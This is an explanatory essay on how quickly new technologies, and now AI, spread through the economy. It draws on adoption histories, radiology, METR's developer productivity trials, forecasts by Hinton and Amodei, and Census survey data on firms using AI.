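Early users that survived later grew faster. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%.

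This is good evidence for the dip but weaker evidence for the rise. The researchers don't know what year each plant started using AI, and their performance records end in 2022, so they couldn't show when the gains overtook the losses. The growth figures also leave out plants that closed, which makes early use look more rewarding than it was across all the plants that tried it.

### Sensible delay and mistaken delay

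A firm can be right to wait even when a technology would already pay for itself. Suppose an insurer can buy a claims program today for $1 million and save $200,000 a year, but expects the price to fall to $500,000 in two years. By waiting, it gives up $400,000 in savings but pays $500,000 less, and comes out $100,000 ahead. If every insurer makes the same calculation, the program will sell badly for two years, even though it works and they all expect to buy it. Rapid improvement can also slow adoption for a while, because buyers don't want to be left with an old version.

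Much of the delay in these histories looks sensible. Farmers tested hybrid seed on a small area before they relied on it. AT&T kept its operators in places too small for automatic switching to pay for itself. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a 2026 paper by McElheran, Yang and colleagues on the same factories, lists cost and the lack of a suitable use among the obstacles to AI, and a plant with no use for AI has good reason not to adopt it.

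Griliches went further and argued that American farmers and seed companies had, on the whole, acted as if they were maximising profit. Where they seemed not to, he predicted that the change would prove less profitable on closer study than it had appeared. That may often be true, but it makes his view hard to refute, because we can always look for another hidden cost.

Mistaken delay is easiest to spot when two groups have the same opportunity and one takes much longer to use it. Mansfield compared industries this way and estimated that, for innovations with the same relative profit and cost, spreading from 10% to 90% of firms took fourteen years less in brewing than in railroads. He suggested that conservative railroad managers might be partly to blame, along with the industry's poor finances and its workers' attitude. Only the managers' conservatism is clearly a mistake. The smaller gaps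 between railroads and the coal and steel industries could have been due to chance.

Sensible and foolish delays both postpone the date when most firms use a technology. A sensible delay should end when wages rise or equipment gets cheaper, and forecasters can watch for those changes. Managers who have misjudged the technology may change their minds after a competitor succeeds with it, but the timing of that is much harder to predict.

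### Technologies that never spread

Hybrid corn, electric motors, automatic switching, tractors and diesel locomotives all came to dominate their markets. Researchers like such cases because they have long, complete records. A technology that a few firms tried and dropped leaves little data, and an adoption lag has no end date if the industry never adopts the technology. Averages from the successes therefore make the usual wait look shorter than it is, and forecasters can't use them to estimate the chance that a new technology will spread at all.

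It is also hard to predict from early sales how widely a technology will spread. Suppose two technologies each start with 1% of a market and a growth rate of 0.4, but one will eventually reach everyone and the other will stop at 20%. After three years, the first has 3.2% of the market and the second has 3.0%. A forecaster could hardly tell them apart, especially with imperfect sales figures.

Griliches could estimate his ceilings because most of the adoption had already happened, but he still revised them. In 1957 he put Louisiana's ceiling at 53% and Mississippi's at 60%. Three years later he expected the South to level off at 70 to 80%.

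## Two predictions about AI at work, in radiology and programming

Farmers and factory owners took years or decades to switch to tools that already worked. Radiologists and programmers are now going through a similar change, and leading figures in AI have predicted how fast it would happen. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, advised in 2016 against training any more radiologists, but ten years later US hospitals struggle to hire enough of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI now writes most of the code at some software companies.

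### Hinton's advice

At a machine learning conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, according to the magazine Inside Story. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

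Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about reading images, and AI soon demonstrated this ability for one disease. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, an AI model from 2017, learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The advice made sense only if reading images was most of the job and hospitals would hand that work to software soon after it became good enough.

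Doctors who ignored the advice have done well. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts radiologists' average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9%. In March 2026 there were about 4,333 vacancies, which took around 130 days to fill. *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, Slashdot's summary of Mousa's article, reports that US training programmes offered 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. It gives a lower salary figure of $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so most of that increase was inflation.

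The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by 2025, but only 48% of radiologists used any AI. In 2026, AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* still put the share at roughly half.

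Hinton admitted in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and said he had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. This is a reasonable defence of the prediction, but not of the advice, which was about the whole profession.

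### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images, according to Slashdot's summary. They spend most of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administrative work. If AI interpreted all the images, each radiologist could therefore handle about 1.6 times as many patients.

Growing demand could absorb even a gain of that size. Mayo's figures imply that it had about 258 radiologists in 2016. It now has 400. If they divide their time in the usual way, their work other than reading images would require 256 radiologists. In that case, even with software that read images perfectly, Mayo would need about as many radiologists as it had when Hinton spoke, unless AI could also do some of their other work.

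Existing tools save less time than that. An AI tool for kidney images saves a Mayo radiologist who helped develop it 15 to 30 minutes per image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). That is a large saving, but it applies to only one kind of image.

Some of the best evidence that AI helps comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the riskiest went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the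 trial doesn't show what would happen without radiologists.

A tool that works at one hospital may do badly at another, because hospitals have different scanners and patients. Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at a new hospital. Epic's sepsis tool also looked much better in its developers' tests than in hospitals. A hospital that refuses to buy such a tool isn't being slow to adopt it, because the tool doesn't work there yet.

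Mousa also blames liability. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue the radiologist, whose insurer pays. If software read the scan alone, it would be much less clear who should pay, and a hospital might not find an insurer willing to cover the risk. Payment rules don't help much either, because US health insurers generally pay for a doctor's interpretation of a scan and seldom pay extra when the hospital uses AI. A hospital therefore has to recover the cost of the software by getting more work out of its radiologists.

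Some hospital leaders think the software is already good enough. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulations allowed it. He cites savings and good results in screening mammography. The AuntMinnie article argues that replacing radiologists would shift the risk to patients. Katz may be right about part of mammography, where radiologists read very large numbers of similar images and rarely need to talk to the patient, but that would still leave most of radiology to people.

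### A pilot that loosens in stages

Regulators can let AI do a doctor's work gradually, as Utah is doing with prescriptions. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how the supervision changes:

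| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

The stages are based on the number of patients, so the pace depends on how quickly people sign up. Nolla would reach the final stage in ten weeks with 50 new patients a week, but it would take almost two years with five a week, even if the AI never made a mistake.

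Five hundred patients may be enough for acne, where most mistakes do little harm, but the same schedule would be much too short for reading mammograms. At the rate in the Swedish trial, 500 women would have about three cancers, far too few to show whether the software misses more than a radiologist would. A cautious regulator needs a much longer trial when serious errors are rare.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

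Programmers don't need a regulator's permission to use AI, and many were using it by early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how much it helped, run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. The tasks took about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

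| Source | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The sample of 16 developers is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is large. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, and weeks of using it hardly changed their view.

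Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it where it didn't help. They already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

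The researchers warned that AI might already speed up people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up the developers in the study too. The 19% result is about tools that are now almost two years old, so it may not reflect AI's effect on programming today.

### What METR has measured since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

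METR thinks these figures are probably too low because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made recruiting harder. The trial therefore missed many cases where AI would have helped most.

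The other methods also have problems. METR (2026) used an AI model to judge how long the work in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff would have taken by hand, and estimated that AI made those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, which is meant as an upper bound. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because workers can save a lot of time on something they wouldn't have made without AI, such as an interactive chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains.

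Because some people refuse to work without AI, METR gave it to everyone in its newest experiment. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is 1.8 times as fast, and Opus 4.6 had come out only in February 2026. The experiment was a pilot with a single task on which progress is easy to measure, so the gain on ordinary work could be much smaller. Still, the newer model clearly helped, and AI very probably speeds up most programmers now.

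### Amodei's 90%

Amodei predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and that it might be writing essentially all of it by March 2026. He expected people to keep deciding what the software should do.

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered by Infobae (October 2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. That was a year after the latest date in Amodei's forecast, but the figure covers only one month, so the company may have passed 90% earlier.

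Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and nobody has a good figure for the whole industry. Two measurements of public code give much lower shares, but both certainly miss a lot. METR reported in February that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That figure excludes all other AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in the public code of AI developers and found them in 17% of pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for approval. Many programmers leave no trace when they use AI, so this figure is a minimum. Surveys show that over 70% of developers use AI every day, but they don't show how much of their code it writes.

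Amodei's date was almost certainly too early for code as a whole, but it was off by perhaps a year or less for companies that were keen on AI, which is a small error compared with Hinton's.

A 90% share also sounds like a bigger change than it is. Suppose a programmer still writes 100 lines a day, as they did before AI, and AI adds 900 more. AI then writes 90% of the code. To know how much AI has changed the job, we need to know what the extra code achieves.

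### More code than software

In June 2025 one company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and found that it met the target in the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company credited about 90% of them to AI.

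The typical pull request also got bigger, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI. Comparing developers who used AI with coworkers who didn't in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and may or may not have come from AI.

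Output hardly changed when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI. The heaviest users eventually tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, but practice alone might not explain that difference, because heavy use may partly be a result of high output. The gain was 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older code fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on old, complicated projects.

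The extra code created a queue for review, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company coped mostly by letting AI do more of the checking. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes than before, which suggests that obvious faults didn't become more common but doesn't rule out an increase in hidden ones.

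He and his colleagues call this company a near-best case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar obstacle across 718 firms. AI made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so only part of the gains reached the firms' output.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI's effect on developers' work through to the software they publish. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had started using AI with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the effect of using all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

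| Measure | Activity with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps had appeared overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen. The apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them, and we can't tell which from the data.

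These developers chose to use AI, so they may have been about to get busier anyway. The researchers matched them with people who had been equally active, and checked that coding tools without AI didn't produce the same pattern. Even if the figures are somewhat too high, that wouldn't explain why lines of code rose so much more than releases.

A formula from METR (2026) shows how faster coding can have a limited effect on the whole job:

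*U* = [*βg*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

- *U* is how many times as much a researcher achieves with AI.
- *β* is the share of time that went on coding before AI.
- *g* is how many times as fast AI makes the coding.
- *σ* measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing what to build. At zero, it can't at all.

Suppose coding took half of someone's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. They achieve 1.8 times as much if *σ* is 0, and 4.5 times as much if it is 2. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25 for a similar quantity, the ease with which AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage. If *σ* is 0.25, the person achieves about 2.0 times as much, and even infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 2.5.

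There is a gap of this kind at Anthropic, where code output has grown far more than the pace of AI progress. Infobae reports that, according to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Doubling the pace of AI progress would be a very big effect, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

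### Why programming changed faster

The two predictions contrast partly because people judge Hinton's by whether hospitals still employ radiologists and Amodei's by how much code AI writes. The gap is narrower if we compare how many people in each job use AI. About half of US radiologists use it in some capacity, and over 70% of developers use it daily. Neither group has disappeared, and in both jobs the work that AI doesn't do limits the gain from AI.

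Programming has still changed much more, probably mainly because mistakes in radiology do more harm. A programmer can test AI's code within minutes and throw it away if it fails. Even after release, a company can often undo a bad change. A radiologist may not learn about a missed tumour for months, and by then the patient may be harder to treat. Hospitals and regulators therefore want good evidence before radiologists use a tool, while programmers can simply try it.

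Programmers also got more general tools. One coding agent can work in many languages and on many kinds of task, and it reads the same text that programmers do. Most of the 700 radiology tools look for particular problems in particular kinds of scan, so a hospital would need many of them to cover what a radiologist reads. This difference may shrink if general models become good at reading scans. It also means the comparison is partly between the narrow AI of the late 2010s and the language models of 2026.

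Software companies could also reorganise around the new tools without outside approval, making complementary investments such as rebuilding their review process. The company that He and colleagues studied let the share of code changes that no person reviewed rise from 11% to 32%. A hospital can't decide by itself to let scans go unread by a doctor. If the unreviewed code hides serious faults, some of programming's apparent lead will have come from putting off the work of dealing with them.

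## Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Programmers adopted AI much faster than radiologists did, so neither job is a reliable guide to the rest of the economy. People who think AI will take decades to transform the economy point to the history of electricity and computers. Their critics think AI can overcome many of the obstacles that slowed those technologies.

### AI as normal technology

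Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow spread in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but not soon. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A new AI method changes the economy only after developers have turned it into products, people have adopted them, and firms and laws have adapted.
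2. Where mistakes do serious harm, people adopt AI slowly because they need evidence that it is safe.
3. Elsewhere, people and organisations still have to change how they work, which takes years.
4. Benchmark scores are poor evidence of usefulness at work, so rising scores don't show that these stages have become shorter.
5. Therefore AI's large economic effects will take decades.

To support the point about safety, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety is a plausible reason, but old methods may also have stayed in use because they predict about as well as newer ones when there are only a few inputs. In that case, the delay is weak evidence of caution.

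Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so developers have to learn how AI fits the work separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules can stop them from applying what they learned at one customer to the next.

One example of a benchmark is the US bar exam, the test for new lawyers, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10%. The exam mostly rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. Preparing a legal filing takes judgment, and there is no single correct answer to mark it against.

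These premises are reasons to expect a delay, but we can't infer its length from them. The figure of "decades" comes from electricity, computers and the internet, so it depends on AI being comparable to them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, disputes this comparison, arguing that gradual early effects don't prove AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later corrected the common misreading that they expect AI progress to stall. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if models keep improving quickly. They therefore thought the surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed many people was mistaken. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against their view.

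Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the argument to beneficial uses and ordinary work. In a May 2026 post, they noted that an attacker can do harm with AI without the slow work of getting an organisation to adopt it. A fraudster, for example, doesn't need to retrain a department or consult a regulator, so some of AI's harms could spread much faster than its benefits.

### Barnett's case from 2021

Matthew Barnett, who later worked at Epoch AI, had made a similar argument in 2021 about transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth. He found it hard to see how such AI could arrive within fifty years, for three reasons. First, most technologies take decades to go from first development to wide impact. Second, people were probably overestimating how general recent AI was, as an earlier generation had with chess programs. Third, regulation would slow AI, as it had slowed nuclear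 power.

Critics replied that the argument was too general, because the same three reasons apply to almost any invention. Someone who had used them in 1981 to predict a fifty-year wait, they said, would have predicted transformative AI for 2031. Barnett answered that he was only listing considerations other forecasters had left out. This is a fair defence of the three reasons, but it doesn't support the estimate of fifty years.

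Barnett changed his mind fairly quickly. In December 2022, in *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), he gave a median of 2047 and a most likely date of around 2035 for the first year the world economy grows by more than 30%. He had been wrong mainly about generality, because language models turned out to be much better at long chains of reasoning than he had expected. He also cut his estimate of the delay from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10, though he still thought other forecasters gave regulation too little weight. He did not list deployment lag among his reasons for the change.

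By the time Barnett debated his colleague Ege Erdil on Epoch AI's podcast, he was arguing for the earlier dates. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected US economic growth to exceed 5% a year by about 2035 to 2040, and Erdil expected it by about 2055 to 2060. This doesn't mean Barnett had moved his forecast again from 2047, because 5% growth in one country is a much lower threshold than 30% growth worldwide.

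### Reasons to expect a faster spread

Factory owners had to buy motors, and sometimes put up a new building, before they gained much from electricity. An AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the same day, through networks and devices they already use.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", since people can have access to a tool and hardly use it. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. A year later it apparently had only 200 million, so the early growth came largely from curious people trying it out.

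The later history of thinking models weakens this reply a little. With GPT-5, OpenAI automated the choice of when ChatGPT thinks for longer, so users didn't have to learn a new habit, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. A developer can change a chatbot setting this way, but it is harder to see how one could change a hospital's rules on who signs off a scan.

Another argument is that AI can do some of the work of fitting itself into a firm. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, makes this case in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. Companies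 that bought computers needed technical staff, security experts and special software, but a capable enough AI could provide all of these itself and plan the training of employees.

AI can't yet do this alone, so OpenAI sends its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up steps that weren't causing delays, because older software had already made them quick. The bottlenecks tend to be regulations and other outside constraints, which better software alone wouldn't remove. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the consequences of not modernising it have become obvious.

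Alexander agrees that regulation is a very strong argument against his view. He expects AI to build a good record in jobs that need no government approval, and then to win approval for others. He also points out that regulation has delayed Waymo by only about five years. But Waymo's cars do one job in a limited number of cities, so the delay may be longer in a profession such as medicine.

The two sides' dates are closer than they sound. Alexander's median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034. Adding his median gap of ten years gives 2044, more than two decades after ChatGPT's release in 2022, so his forecast could also be described as "decades". This sum is only rough, because medians don't add up exactly, and in the scenario he finds most likely, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. The two sides disagree more about how much delay will remain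 once AI can do most office work.

Firms that are slow to change may also lose out to new ones. In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman suggests that nimble start-ups, countries with few regulations, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could outcompete more cautious rivals. An old insurer might take seven years to reorganise its claims department, but a new insurer could build one around AI from the start. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that younger firms were more likely to use AI.

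But a new insurer would still need a licence and customers, and safety laws would apply to it too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recklessness didn't help self-driving car companies, since Cruise closed, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and the more careful Waymo pulled ahead. Tesla, which they also counted among the aggressive companies, now runs driverless taxis in several cities, so the pattern is less clear than when they wrote.

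The last argument for speed is that AI developers can use AI in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. METR estimates that this may already have roughly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI builds a better one.

Faster research doesn't shorten every stage, though. In the insurance example, three years passed between the demonstration and the product, and another seven before most insurers used it. Doubling the speed of development would save at most a year and a half out of ten. To save much more, better AI would also have to shorten the seven years, perhaps by retraining staff and converting old records. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would overcome limits outside the AI system, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to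 be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share was about 10%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share rose to more than 17%. It was 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's tabulation of the survey, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The new wording added about as much to the share as the following eleven months of growth.

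The survey's wording has since changed again because of an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The answers have hardly changed so far, and the share of firms reporting use was 25.0% at the start of November.

Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the spread of hybrid corn, and the same kind of curve allows a rough comparison of AI with older technologies. If all firms eventually use AI, the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% implies a growth rate of about 0.5 per year. Answers to the older question give nearly the same rate. At that pace, AI would go from 10% of firms to 90% in a little under nine years, reaching half of firms around the end of 2028. Hybrid corn spread about as fast in Alabama, while electric motors took more than three times as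 long to spread through factories.

This comparison favors AI. The Census figure counts any firm that used AI even once in two weeks, whereas the corn figure measures the share of land and the electricity figure measures the share of power. The ceiling may also be well below 100%. Only about 10% of businesses answered the survey in the winter of 2025–26, so those that did may not be typical.

The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, so we can check their forecasts. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, reported by TechInformed, found that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Later forecasts were much more accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that the actual rate by the end of June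 was in line with that. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months, and that the actual share from mid-June to early November was about 21% to 25%.

Adoption forecasts therefore aren't necessarily too early. But these forecasts were easy to make, because firms were predicting their own use of products already on sale, only six months ahead. A forecast of how many insurers will have rebuilt their claims departments by 2035 has none of those advantages.

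### From trying a chatbot to reorganising the work

Individuals took up AI sooner than firms did. A 2024 survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. They compared this with the personal computer, which had reached only 20% three years after its first mass-market product. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive while chatbots can be free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each. They think AI may well have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use.

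*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in the same series of surveys used generative AI for work by November 2025. At about the same time, the Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI. Much of the gap arises because most firms are tiny, and smaller firms use AI less. By October 2026, the average rate over six surveys was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees but 21.1% for firms with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer version of the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. Weighting firms by their number of employees raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%, which closes more than half of the gap.

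Some employees also use AI when their firm doesn't. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI without the firm adopting it in this sense. An employee at an insurer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter would count as an AI user in a survey of people, but the insurer might not count as one in a survey of firms, and its claims process hasn't changed.

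Other surveys give much higher figures for firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which asked 1,719 people about their organisations, and with payment records from the financial company Ramp. *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (USAFacts, 2026) reports a separate Census survey of households. The table is ordered roughly from the loosest definition of use to the strictest.

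| What counts as use | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% of US adults | June 2025 | USAFacts |
| A person uses generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| An organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | McKinsey, in Benaich |
| An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% | Published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
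| A firm paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% | September 2026 | Ramp, in Benaich |
| A firm used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| A firm used AI in four or more functions | About 8% | Winter 2025–26 | Calculated from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |

These figures also differ because they cover different businesses. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and Ramp's data covers only businesses whose payments it records. The Census survey covers firms from giant retailers to one-person plumbing businesses, so it is the best guide to the typical American firm, although the weighted figure is a better guide to the typical employee.

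The 8% comes from the finding that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. Even the other 43% may not have reorganised anything. Two thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks, and most of those that had replaced some tasks with AI had replaced only a few.

The definition of AI use is also a problem in medicine. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which most US doctors said they used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. It would be correct to say that most doctors use AI, but patients would learn almost nothing from this about AI's role in their diagnosis.

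### Effects on output and jobs so far

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. If AI had already transformed many firms, their executives should have noticed. More than two thirds of those surveyed used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

Employers expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expect it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The productivity forecast is modest. Figures in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imply that workers are about 25% more productive while using AI. At that rate, using AI for only about two and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week would produce a 1.4% gain.

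The Census Bureau has asked firms twice how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses in a few occupations, including copywriting and translation. Critics of the "normal technology" view would expect AI to spread quickly in jobs like translation, because translators can deliver their work over the internet and their customers can often switch to AI without reorganising anything.

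Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the evidence on economy-wide productivity as early and mixed, although researchers can measure gains in narrow tasks. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, but he thinks average economic growth and low unemployment so far support their view of its economic effects.

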